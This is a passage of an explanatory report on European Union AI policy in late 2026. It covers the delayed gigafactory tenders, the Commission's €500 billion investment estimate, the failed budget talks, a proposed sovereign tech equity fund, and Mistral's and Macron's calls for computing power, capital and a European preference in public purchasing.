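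The Commission therefore had some grounds for saying that its AI plan was advancing. Its progress report, as summarised by The Brussels Times, counted the AI factories as achievements and described the gigafactories as "moving forward". On the morning of the summit, Stanciuc wrote in The Next Web that the gigafactory plan had "yet to fully take off", and in the article's summary the plan "stalls". The Commission was assessing the whole programme, of which the gigafactories were the largest part. For the gigafactories alone, The Next Web's description is closer to the facts, although "stalls" is a little too strong for a tender that was still open and attracting new consortia.

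### Which targets did governments miss?

On 8 November, Politico reported that EU governments had missed important goals on AI safety and infrastructure. The Chinese news article *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (陈, 2026) includes its findings. The countries named in the article were late in appointing authorities to supervise the AI Act, a legal duty unrelated to data centres. On gigafactories, the article blames slow governments as a group without naming any.

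Governments had failed to submit the funding paperwork. Each country that wanted to support a gigafactory had to tell EuroHPC how much it would pay and choose between the medium and large sites. EuroHPC set the deadline, but taking part was voluntary, so a country that offered nothing broke no law. A country's promise became binding only once it had made a firm commitment.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, still saw the delay as a political failure. He argued that governments that cannot finish their own work on time should stop accusing the EU of missing its chances.

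The Commission has also set an aim of at least tripling the EU's overall data centre capacity. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to achieve this, but the Parliament and the ministers were still negotiating it in November 2026, so the aim was not binding. The aim also applies to the EU as a whole and lies years in the future, so no country could have missed it before the Dublin summit.

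Sources give different dates for the EU's target of tripling its data centre capacity. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* (Wade, 2026) gives the Commission's period of five to seven years, and *EU tech chief says bloc needs to triple data centre capacity* (Sherlock, 2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in October "within seven years". *Ireland is the cautionary tale for Europe’s Cloud and AI Development Act*, by the campaign group Balanced Economy Project, gives 2035. The difference may come from when the period starts, since seven years after a law takes effect in 2028 would be 2035.

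When the Commission presented its proposals in June, data centre capacity was expected to more than double in the coming years, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). Much of the increase may therefore happen without the law. The aim also sets no conditions on who owns the data centres, so new ones built by Amazon or Microsoft would count in full.

RAND, an American research organisation, criticised this kind of target in its response to the Commission's consultation on the law. It advised the EU to aim for a percentage of the world's AI computing power instead. Europe could triple its capacity and still fall behind if the United States and China grew faster.

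### Why the gigafactories were late

EuroHPC's only stated reason for the second extension was that governments needed more time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. The dates support this. Under the June rules, governments had to make firm commitments six weeks before bidding closed, so the original deadline required them by 1 October. But eurozone governments do not have to publish their draft budgets until 15 October, and their parliaments have until the end of December to pass them. Under the new deadline, commitments for medium sites are due around 24 December.

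The governments were late, but EuroHPC had set a deadline that many of them would have struggled to meet. It did not extend the deadline for the large sites again, perhaps because the countries backing those sites had already found the money.

Stanciuc attributed the delay to the dispute among governments over how much of the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget should go to competitiveness. The dispute did not stop anyone from bidding, but it left €8 billion of the €10 billion in public money uncertain, because the national contributions to the expansion depend on the EU's. That uncertainty might well lead a cautious investor to wait.

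The repeated changes annoyed bidders. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for České Radiokomunikace's gigafactory project and used to be the Czech government's AI envoy, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. He wanted predictable rules and less waiting for "more and more papers". His company stood to gain from a quick decision because it was further ahead than many possible rivals.

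Private money could be harder to find than public money. Private investment in AI in Europe was $21 billion in 2025, compared with almost $286 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University. The gigafactories need about as much private money over several years as the whole European AI sector attracted in 2025. The comparison is rough, because infrastructure funds and banks that would not back a start-up may lend to a data centre with a guaranteed customer.

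#### Power and permits

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited by McNeil. This makes European computing less competitive, but it may matter less for a gigafactory because the chips are a much bigger expense. A site that uses 140 megawatts all year would pay about €60 million more if its electricity cost €100 per megawatt-hour instead of €50. A €5 billion building cost, spread over five years, comes to €1 billion a year.

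Getting connected to the grid can be a more serious obstacle. In Ireland, data centres have grown faster than the network. They used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, compared with about 3% across the EU, and from 2022 the grid operator largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. EuroHPC requires bidders to show that they have enough power capacity, which favours companies that secured a connection years ago.

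Permits are slow in many countries, and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would speed them up for new data centres. But the Commission wanted construction of the gigafactories to begin in 2027, and EU laws often take two years or more to negotiate, so the Act could easily come too late for the first phase. RAND suggested creating special zones in suitable regions to guarantee quick construction.

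Local opposition could also slow the plans. According to Wade, whose article supports the campaigners, thousands of people marched in Dublin about a week before the summit to demand a halt to new large data centres, with protests in Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza as well. In the United States, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 (AI Policy Bulletin, 2026). In the same publication, Salvatore d'Ambrosio proposed amending the EU law to give towns a say in the projects and a share of the benefits.

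Power, permits and protests are reasons to doubt the data centres' opening dates, but they do not explain why the call for bids closed late. They affect a data centre once somebody has chosen a site for it, and the EU had not reached that stage.

#### Who would use them

A gigafactory also needs customers for the computing time that governments don't buy. The Balanced Economy Project doubts that European businesses have been short of data centres on the continent, and rejects a shortage as the cause of Europe's dependence on American technology companies. There is some evidence of demand in the Czech project, where two companies, Multiverse Computing of Spain and Polarise of Germany, wanted to take tens of megawatts of capacity between them. That would fill a good part of the first phase, but a signed agreement in one country is weak evidence of demand for seven sites.

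To address weak European demand, the June rules let consortia take on international "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies, as major customers, and those customers can keep operational control of the computing power they rent. This fits poorly with the plan's purpose. Most of the chips will also be American. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to its announcement, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. Operators that buy American chips must comply with any US restrictions on their use.

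## What is the €500 billion for, and who would pay?

The €500 billion is the Commission's estimate of what Europe needs to invest in AI and the technology behind it. Nobody has adopted it as a budget or promised to pay it. Von der Leyen gave the figure at the press conference after the Dublin summit and said the money should come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. Two weeks later the leaders met to negotiate that budget and failed to agree.

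### What von der Leyen said

Von der Leyen told reporters that her goals for AI would take massive investment, "at least 500 billion euros according to our own estimates." The goals she had just listed were to spread the use of AI quickly, to strengthen Europe's technological capacity and independence, and to set clear rules that people can trust. The quotation is translated from *Von der Leyen* (2026), a Ritzau news agency report in the Danish newspaper B.T. *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor*, from the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, has almost the same wording.

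News reports disagree about what the €500 billion would buy. B.T. and EconoTimes presented it as investment in computing power. The Austrian agency APA, in trend.at's *Von der Leyen* (2026), said it would also go towards developing Europe's own frontier models. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an investor site's article from 25 November that draws on Politico, described about €500 billion as the Commission's estimate for technological sovereignty in general, which covers more than AI.

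Von der Leyen herself said on 30 November that the sum would include mining the minerals needed for chips, building computing technology and supplying a great deal of energy, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). The broad reading is therefore safer. However, the reports from Dublin don't mention mining, so she may have widened what the figure covers since first using it.

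None of these reports gives a period for the investment or explains how the Commission reached its estimate. Spending €500 billion over three years would be a huge effort, but over fifteen years it might be little more than companies would spend anyway. It is also unclear whether the total includes the €200 billion that InvestAI is meant to raise, or the data centres that American companies already plan to build in Europe.

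The EU had launched nothing on the scale of the €500 billion push that NewsIreland.EU's headline attributed to it. EconoTimes more accurately called the figure a stated need rather than an adopted funding goal.

### How large the sum is

The €500 billion estimate is about 17 times the €30 billion planned for the gigafactories and 2.5 times InvestAI's €200 billion goal. As an illustration, if Europe spread it over seven years, the length of an EU budget, it would come to about €71 billion a year.

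| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| €500 billion spread over seven years | €71 billion |
| Plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | about €570 billion |
| Estimated Chinese investment in AI in 2025 | about €75–85 billion |
| Private investment in European AI companies in 2025 | about €18 billion |

The American figure comes from the companies' announcements in early 2026. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Microsoft had spent more than $37 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Together the four planned to invest about $650 billion in one year, more than the Commission thinks Europe needs over an unknown number of years. Some of that money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some pays for data centres in Europe.

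The Chinese figure is a mid-2025 forecast by Bank of America of 600–700 billion yuan of investment in AI that year, more than half of it from the government. €71 billion a year would bring Europe close to that level. But the EU's next budget doesn't start until 2028, and China has probably raised its spending since 2025.

The EU could afford the sum in principle. Its economy produced about €18 trillion in 2024, so €71 billion a year would be roughly 0.4% of output. Draghi's 2024 report put Europe's additional investment needs at €750–800 billion a year for the whole economy, including energy and defence. AI would account for about a tenth of that. But Europe has not found the money for the rest of Draghi's list either, and the same governments and investors would have to pay for both.

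### How much private investors would have to provide

Von der Leyen said on 30 November that most of the money would come from the private sector. She gave no ratio of private to public money, and the ratios in her earlier plans differ widely. In February 2025 she told an audience in Paris that €10 billion for AI factories would "unlock over ten times more private investment" (von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Under the gigafactory plan, private investors are expected to contribute only about two euros for each public euro.

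Taxpayers would have to pay about €45 billion of the €500 billion at the Paris ratio, or about €167 billion at the gigafactory ratio. The Commission has asked for roughly €50 billion for all digital technology in the next EU budget, so the lower amount is feasible, but the higher one would also need large national contributions. The gigafactory ratio seems more realistic for data centres, because the Commission settled on it after hearing from companies that wanted to build them.

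The EU has relied on high ratios of total investment to public money before. Under the "Juncker Plan" of 2015, €21 billion of public guarantees and money was supposed to produce €315 billion of investment. The official count exceeded that target, but the European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that the count was too high in some cases and that some projects could have found money without the plan. A similar programme for AI could easily look successful if its count included data centres that companies were going to build anyway.

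Europe has plenty of savings. According to Draghi, EU households saved €1.39 trillion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States. Much of this is in bank deposits, and pension funds and insurers face tax, insolvency and supervision rules that differ between countries. The EU's answer is the Savings and Investments Union, a set of laws meant to ease investment between member countries. In Dublin, von der Leyen called for its completion.

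When the leaders met in February, they appeared to agree to finish it by the end of 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Von der Leyen said then that she would consider going ahead with a smaller group of countries if they made no progress. At the same meeting, France and Germany disagreed over Eurobonds, debt that the EU countries would issue together. Joint debt could pay for AI without waiting for private investors or taking money from other parts of the budget. It would also make German taxpayers partly responsible for repaying it, which is a large part of why German governments have resisted the idea for years.

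European savers already put a lot of money into American technology companies because those companies have earned more. Simpler rules might keep some of that money in Europe, but they can't make a European data centre or model developer profitable. Investors would also need to believe that European AI will make money before they put in a sum this large.

### The European Competitiveness Fund

Costa said in Dublin that the next long-term budget and the new European Competitiveness Fund would play a decisive role, according to Anadolu Ajansı. The fund would combine many existing EU programmes for technology and industry. The Commission proposed it in July 2025 as part of that budget, which would total almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034.

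The Commission advertised the fund at €409 billion, but that total includes €175 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The fund itself would have about €234 billion. More than half of that would go to defence, security and space, and about €51.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the €500 billion, would go to what the proposal calls "digital leadership". The amount for AI could be a good deal lower than €51.5 billion, because that money would also have to cover areas such as cybersecurity and telecoms networks. It could also be somewhat higher if AI projects get money from the research or defence parts.

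Governments disagree over the size of the whole budget and what it should pay for. Germany called the increase unacceptable as soon as the Commission proposed it, at a time when national governments were cutting their own spending. The Netherlands and Sweden also want a smaller total, but with a larger share for research and industry. All three countries pay in more than they receive. Poorer countries want to protect money for their regions, and countries with strong farming lobbies want to protect payments to farmers. Some countries belong to both groups. If the total is fixed, a larger Competitiveness Fund leaves less money for regions and farmers.

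There is also an argument about who would get the Competitiveness Fund's money. Regional funds give each country a share that its government knows in advance. Money from the Competitiveness Fund would mostly go to the best projects, wherever they are. That makes sense if the aim is to build strong companies, but governments in central and eastern Europe fear that most of the money would go to large firms in France and Germany.

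Ireland's position shows the trade-off. Martin hosted a summit that called for more investment in AI, yet he opposed cuts to farm payments and rejected a digital tax, as NewsIreland.EU reported. A digital tax could have given the EU new revenue, but it would have fallen on the American technology companies that employ many people in Ireland.

### The failed budget summit of November

Costa had wanted a deal by the end of 2026 since at least January, when he planned an extra summit for late November to prepare one (Agence Europe's *António Costa plans extraordinary European summit in late November* (2026)). He presented his compromise proposal on 21 November, eight days after Dublin, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). The European Council (2026) agenda for 26 and 27 November listed the budget, financing for Ukraine and the leadership of the European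 Central Bank. AI was not a separate item, so the Competitiveness Fund was the main way it could come up.

On the first day, The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026) put the budget under negotiation at €1.5 trillion. The Commission's figure is almost €2 trillion, though part of the gap may come from different ways of counting inflation and the repayment of old debt. Costa promised to keep national contributions at a "reasonable" level.

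The talks ended without a deal early on Friday, after 15 hours. Μπαζαίος (2026) wrote in the Greek news report *Ευρωπαϊκός προϋπολογισμός* that they had exposed deep disagreement about Europe's economic and strategic priorities. The headline of Euronews' *EU summit ends in disarray as leaders cling to red lines* (2026) included a quote describing the meeting as "a lot of political theatre". Costa called the meeting a "necessary step" towards political approval in December, according to Executive Digest's Portuguese report *UE/Cimeira* (2026).

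Costa may be right, though he had to say something like that. Leaders failed to agree on a long-term budget in November 2012 but reached a deal the following February. After failing again in February 2020, they agreed that July. If they don't reach a deal in December this time, the talks will run into France's presidential election in April 2027, when a French president would find it especially hard to accept less money for farmers.

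The earlier deals are less encouraging for AI. Before the 2013 agreement, the Commission proposed €9.2 billion for broadband and other digital networks, and the leaders cut this to €1 billion in the final bargaining. Unlike farmers and regional governments, the future users of a broadband network mostly could not say exactly what they would lose from a cut. The same is true of companies that might one day use a European data centre.

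Even with a deal in December, the Parliament would still have to consent to the budget and agree the Competitiveness Fund's detailed rules with the ministers. No money from the new budget can be paid out before January 2028.

### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

In Dublin, von der Leyen said she saw a shared will among the leaders to finance technological sovereignty, and she promised an ambitious proposal at their next meeting. On 25 November, the day before that meeting, the Commission announced plans for a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which is probably at least part of what she had promised. But the leaders are not due to return to AI until 5 February 2027, so a fuller plan could still follow.

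The fund would buy shares in European companies, mainly in AI and quantum computing, and its investments would be larger, riskier and longer-term than those of the EU's existing schemes (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*). The EU, national governments and bodies such as the European Investment Bank would put in public money first to attract private investors.

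The EU already helps companies at earlier stages. Its European Innovation Council can invest up to €30 million in a company, and the newer Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*. A Commission official told reporters that larger amounts were missing. That is a fair point for developers of frontier models. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single round in 2025, more than five times the Scaleup fund's limit.

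Unlike a grant, a shareholding also lets the public gain if the company succeeds, and a large European shareholder can make a foreign takeover harder. Virkkunen told reporters that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance" (Stanciuc). Europe attracts only around 5% of the world's venture capital, according to the Financial Times report that Stanciuc cites.

On the other hand, officials would have to choose which companies to invest in, or choose who makes those decisions. A large public investor can push up share prices and crowd out private funds, and governments may press it to rescue national favourites. The Commission has limited this danger in the Scaleup fund by having EQT, a Swedish private equity firm, manage it. The fund has €5 billion, which the Commission hopes to raise to €25 billion. It made its first investments only in autumn 2026, so its record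 is too short to show whether this approach works.

The new fund's €50 billion is also far from certain. The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* gives no amount and describes the Quantum Act, a proposed law that the fund still needs, as laying "the groundwork" for it. Virkkunen called €50 billion a "starting point", and the final size depends on the long-term budget, which the leaders failed to settle the next day. Even €50 billion would cover only a tenth of the Commission's €500 billion.

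### The industrial AI blueprint

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a report called *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity – A Human-Centric Blueprint*. Snabe is a Danish businessman and former co-chief executive of the software company SAP. The report was due in March 2027, but he delivered a first version early because AI was advancing so fast, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

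The blueprint names six sectors where Europe should use AI: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. It proposes ten initiatives for the Commission and industry, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months. They include AI for preventive healthcare and precision farming, and a stronger European role in advanced chips. To make these possible, Snabe wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. He believes Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The blueprint also contains ideas for reforming taxes and the welfare state, according to Gaveas's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (2026).

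None of this is EU policy yet. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the report as non-binding. The Commission has promised only to review the recommendations and has asked the public for comments.

The most expensive recommendation is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. NewsIreland.EU calls this an EU target and says it would triple the present share, which fits the earlier estimates of 4% to 5%. This is much harder than tripling Europe's own capacity, because even if world capacity only doubled by 2030, Europe would need six times what it has now.

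McKinsey estimated in April 2025 that the world would invest $5.2 trillion in data centres for AI by 2030. Fifteen percent of that is $780 billion, or about €680 billion. A share of investment is not the same as a share of capacity, but the calculation suggests that €500 billion might not be enough for the 15% goal, let alone for mines, power supplies and frontier models. American companies could supply some of the difference by building in Europe, though that would do little for the continent's independence.

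However, Snabe himself said that "the winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI", but the society best at using it responsibly (NewsIreland.EU). If he is right, helping hospitals and factories adopt AI is more urgent than building European frontier models, and adoption costs far less than data centres. Von der Leyen argues that Europe needs both, because a country that relies on foreign AI leaves its progress "at the mercy of others". The June cut-off makes her concern hard to dismiss, but it is an argument for having enough European capacity to keep essential services running, which could cost much less than a 15% share of the world's computing.

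In June 2026, forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns that Snabe, the chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, might have a conflict of interest (Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). The Commission answered that he would suspend his roles on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026).

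Siemens sells automation and industrial software, so it would gain from almost any programme to bring AI into factories. In 2025 its chief executive called for changes to the EU's AI rules, and Snabe's recommendations include simpler rules. This interest is a reason for the Commission to look for advice elsewhere before it decides how to spend the money. It doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and an envoy for industrial AI needs to know industry.

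### Objections to spending this much

#### Too many data centres

Companies around the world are building data centres faster than AI earns money, and some investors fear a crash like the one in telecoms after 2000. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and much of it went unused for years. The cable kept its value for later users, but AI chips lose much of theirs within about five years. A data centre that is half empty in its first years may therefore never recover its cost.

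Europe has so little computing power that it would struggle to build more than it needs. It could still suffer from overbuilding elsewhere, because a glut in the United States would push down the price of computing time and leave European operators unable to compete. That is a reason to build in stages, as the gigafactory rules require. Waiting for a crash and then renting cheap American capacity would save money, but the US government could still cut off access.

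#### Weak demand

Von der Leyen answered doubts about demand by citing how many businesses use AI. She said 37% of European businesses do, and 66% of Finnish ones (B.T.). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that only 20% of businesses with at least ten employees did in 2025. The 37% and 20% figures are probably based on different definitions and dates. Neither is strong evidence of demand for European computing power, because a firm counts as a user even if just a few employees have an AI assistant that runs in an American company's data centre.

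Demand for AI is growing quickly, so too little overall demand is unlikely to be the problem. But European suppliers have to win a share of it from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which offer more services and have lower costs. Governments could help by buying from European companies, as Macron urged in Dublin. They would then pay twice, first to help build the data centres and then through higher prices for using them, unless the European suppliers became competitive in the meantime.

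#### Electricity

A large gigafactory might cost €5 billion and use about 140 megawatts. If all the €500 billion went into sites like this, it would pay for 100 of them, which together would use about 120 terawatt-hours a year. That is around 5% of the EU's electricity, and more than all its data centres use today. The true figure would be lower, since much of the money is meant for other things.

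An extra 5% over a decade would be manageable for Europe as a whole, but data centres cluster in a few places where the grid is already full. Von der Leyen has at least recognised this by including energy in the €500 billion, though that leaves less of the money for computing. If AI disappoints, governments will find it easier to defend new power stations and grid connections, which homes and factories could also use, than chips.

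#### Money for foreign chip makers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion, about $35 billion of which goes to Nvidia. If Europe spent half of the €500 billion on data centres at that ratio, roughly €150 billion would go to Nvidia or its rivals, nearly all of them American. This would make the programme one of the American chip industry's largest customers, although it is meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

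Supporters can fairly reply that Europe could keep using the chips it had already bought if Washington later restricted exports. Some of the money would also return to Europe through TSMC's orders from ASML. The alternative is to wait for European AI chips that could compete with Nvidia's, which nobody expects soon.

The EU is spending comparatively little on that alternative. In November 2026 the Commission committed €525 million to a European Chip Design Platform, including €440 million in grants for start-ups, according to EconoTimes. The total is about a thousandth of the €500 billion. The proposed Chips Act 2.0 could add more, but like the gigafactories' expansion and the new equity fund, it would compete for money in a budget the leaders have not yet agreed.

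## What did Mistral and Macron ask for?

Arthur Mensch and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both wanted governments to help European AI companies keep up with American and Chinese rivals. In a post on X at the time of the Dublin summit, Macron called for more investment and faster decisions. He said European AI companies should have access to computing power, capital and customers within Europe, Xinhua reported. The leaders backed more investment in general but adopted none of the measures needed to achieve this.

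### Mistral as a business

Mensch, previously at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. The company started by developing models, many of them free to download, and earned money by adapting them for large organisations such as the bank HSBC and the French armed forces. Soufi (2026), in *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA*, described Mistral as Europe's big technological bet against Silicon Valley.

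In September 2026 Mistral sold €3 billion of new shares at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence, the EU risks being colonized*. The Scaleup Europe Fund and the private equity firm PSG co-led it. Nvidia, BlackRock funds, Luxembourg and ASML also invested, and ASML had put in €1.3 billion a year earlier. The EU had therefore helped finance Mistral through the Scaleup fund before Mensch spoke to its leaders.

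Mistral wants the money partly for data centres (Uffindell, 2026, *Mistral AI Raises €3bn for Sovereign AI*). It had already borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Those chips were for a site near Paris that uses about 44 megawatts. The company eventually plans to reach one gigawatt, more than 20 times as much.

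Mistral has sold some of that capacity before building it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, named five customers that bought computing power for several years ahead: ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM, and the French public investment institution Caisse des Dépôts. These contracts make it easier to borrow for construction, but they are weaker evidence of ordinary demand because ASML owns part of Mistral and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state.

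Microsoft may be the most important customer. In July it agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal helps Mistral pay for its data centres, but an American company will use some of Europe's scarce computing power.

### What Mensch argued for

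Mensch spoke to the leaders in private. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) reported that they discussed with him and Hinton how Europe could build an AI industry and develop the technology responsibly. Mensch's part covered what AI could do for the economy and how Europe could develop more of its own, according to an AFP preview published by eNCA. His public statements from the months before are a better guide to his advice.

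In October Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The head of DeepL, a German translation software company, agreed that "we need our own models". Mensch had also rejected American chief executives' calls to slow AI development.

The word "leftovers" is an exaggeration for most uses of AI, since European companies could buy nearly all the leading American models in November 2026. It fits Mythos 5 better, because only selected organisations could use that model and American ones regained access to it first in June. If the most capable models increasingly go to selected customers, Europeans may have to wait longer or accept weaker versions.

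Mensch's argument works only if Europe can produce a model good enough to replace the ones it might lose. Mistral still trails its main rivals, and a government could spend heavily on the company without closing the gap. Mensch would probably answer that Mistral trails because it has had much less computing power. That is plausible, but Chinese developers have built better models than Mistral's despite American limits on the chips they can buy.

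In July, Mistral also urged France to reserve cheap power for European AI companies (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). It argued that American companies would otherwise buy the electricity cheaply and sell it back to Europeans as AI services at a far higher price. France has power to spare, with net exports of about 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. But the state electricity company earns the same from an American customer as from a French one, and a special price for Mistral would have to comply with the EU's limits on state aid.

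Mistral stood to gain from almost everything Mensch and Macron wanted. Public money for computing could pay for its data centres, larger investment funds could buy its shares, and a preference for European suppliers could bring it government contracts. The leaders still had good reason to listen to Mensch, because few people in Europe know more about what it takes to develop a large model.

### Computing power: Macron's gigawatt

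Two days after the summit, Macron specified that he wanted Europe to have one gigawatt of new computing capacity before the end of 2028, with part of it reserved for European companies. According to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026), he put the cost at about €50 billion over five years and said the capacity would allow Mistral to "stay in the competition, or even go further".

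One gigawatt is more than the roughly 840 megawatts that all seven planned gigafactories would need together if they use H100 chips. The cost is realistic, since it is close to Nvidia's estimate of $50–60 billion for a data centre of that size. The date is much more ambitious. Macron allowed two years for the capacity but five for the money, and Njeh's report gives no breakdown that would explain the difference. Some of the €50 billion may be for running costs or replacing chips.

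Macron's target is also the same size as Mistral's own plan, so he may have meant the same data centres. If so, Europe would get much less new capacity than the two announcements combined suggest.

A government can reserve computing power in two ways. It can buy computing time, as the EU plans to do at the gigafactories, and pass it on to European developers free or at a discount. Taxpayers then pay for any hours that nobody uses. Or the government can provide something a data centre operator needs, such as land or a grid connection, on condition that the operator keeps a share of its capacity for European customers. That costs the state less, but an operator that finds the condition too strict can build elsewhere.

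The EU already gives start-ups free computing time through its AI factories, but in November 2026 it had no general rule requiring operators to reserve capacity for European companies.

A rule that favours European companies has to define which companies count as European. Under the EU treaties, a company established in one member country can generally do business in the others on equal terms, whoever owns it. Google's Irish subsidiary therefore has many of the same rights as Mistral. A stricter test based on ownership would exclude the subsidiary, but officials would then have to decide how many South Korean and American shareholders Mistral could have and still qualify.

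France depends heavily on foreign investors for its AI plans. *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in the country. Macron can reasonably welcome that money while asking for some capacity to be kept for Europeans, but it would be harder for him to exclude foreign owners altogether.

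### Capital: larger funds and pension savings

Mistral needed South Korean and American investors to raise billions. Macron wanted more of that money to come from Europe. On 15 November he pointed to the existing public-private fund for companies that need very large investments and to a planned fund for technological sovereignty, but gave no amounts for either. The Commission announced its Sovereign Tech Equity Fund ten days later.

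Public funds of this kind are small compared with what savers hold, so the Savings and Investments Union could matter more in the long run. Common rules would not be enough, though, because a pension fund with €100 billion will not spend months examining a €5 million investment. It needs a venture capital fund large enough to take its money.

The Commission has proposed several parts of this union. In 2025 it proposed changes to the rules for workplace and personal pensions in November and more central supervision of Europe's financial markets in December. In March 2026 it proposed "EU Inc.", an optional company form that would be the same in every member country.

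Pooling pension money would also draw much more heavily on some countries than on others. France, Germany and Italy pay most pensions out of current workers' contributions, so they have comparatively little pension money to invest. Dutch pension funds hold roughly half of the eurozone's pension fund assets. Much of the money would therefore come from the retirement savings of Dutch workers, who may want a good reason to invest in a French AI company.

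Governments can encourage such investment without forcing it. In 2019 France persuaded insurers and other large investors to promise €6 billion for technology companies, and it secured more promises in 2023. The investors chose the funds themselves, which protected savers from the worst political pressure and also meant that the state could not direct the money to any particular company.

The EU's record suggests that capital will be the hardest of Macron's three requests to meet. In *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum looks like all*, Gupta (2026) argues that the EU meets its technology targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private investors. The AI factories and gigafactories fit this pattern so far, though the gigafactories' main problem has been government delays rather than reluctant investors.

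### Customers: a preference for European suppliers

Macron wanted more public contracts to go to European companies. Public bodies in the EU spend about 14% of the bloc's economic output on goods and services. Only a small part of that goes on AI, but a contract with a ministry or hospital network can give a young company steady income and a well-known customer to cite as a reference.

Under a European preference, a public buyer can limit a contract to European suppliers, require a minimum share of European content, or give European bids extra points. It can also treat European bids as cheaper than they are when it compares prices. Suppose an American company offers a service for €10 million and a European company offers it for €11 million. With a 15% preference, the buyer treats the European bid as if it were €9.35 million and chooses it, but still pays the full €11 million, which is €1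 million more than the American bid.

EU law already lets buyers set security or data protection requirements, which can favour European suppliers. The Commission took this approach in a tender for its own cloud services, worth up to €180 million, which it opened in October 2025. It scored bidders on how far they depended on foreign law, owners and technology. National governments can also build their own software. In January 2026 France told its ministries to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027.

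An explicit preference is much less advanced. In January 2025 the Commission promised to propose one for strategic sectors and technologies as part of a reform of purchasing rules in 2026. The Industrial Accelerator Act it proposed in March 2026 contains European-content rules for products such as steel, cars and batteries, but not for AI models. Any purchasing rules in the Cloud and AI Development Act will not be binding until the Parliament and the ministers agree on a text.

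Some large customers also want a preference for European suppliers. Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and Voice, which represent business technology users in Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Germany, called for one in a joint declaration. They also wanted tax incentives for private companies that choose European technology, and help for those that change supplier. Favouring domestic suppliers over foreign ones is protectionism in the ordinary sense of the word, though the associations insisted that this was "not a form of protectionism". Their support shows that the idea appeals to some of the companies that would bear its costs.

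The United States could retaliate against a European purchasing rule that helped Mistral, and Mistral and its customers could then lose business in America. The US and the EU both belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that opens many public contracts to each other's companies, with exceptions for national security. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in a dispute over the EU's digital rules. The list of possible targets included Mistral, SAP and Siemens, as well as Amadeus and Capgemini, two of the companies that later bought computing power Mistral had not yet built.

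### Ireland and the case for open markets

Ireland had strong reasons to resist a preference based on ownership. Google, Meta, Microsoft and many other American companies run much of their European business from there. Ten companies, most of them American-owned, paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024. If the EU directed public contracts away from such companies, Ireland could lose jobs and tax revenue while the main benefits went to France and Germany.

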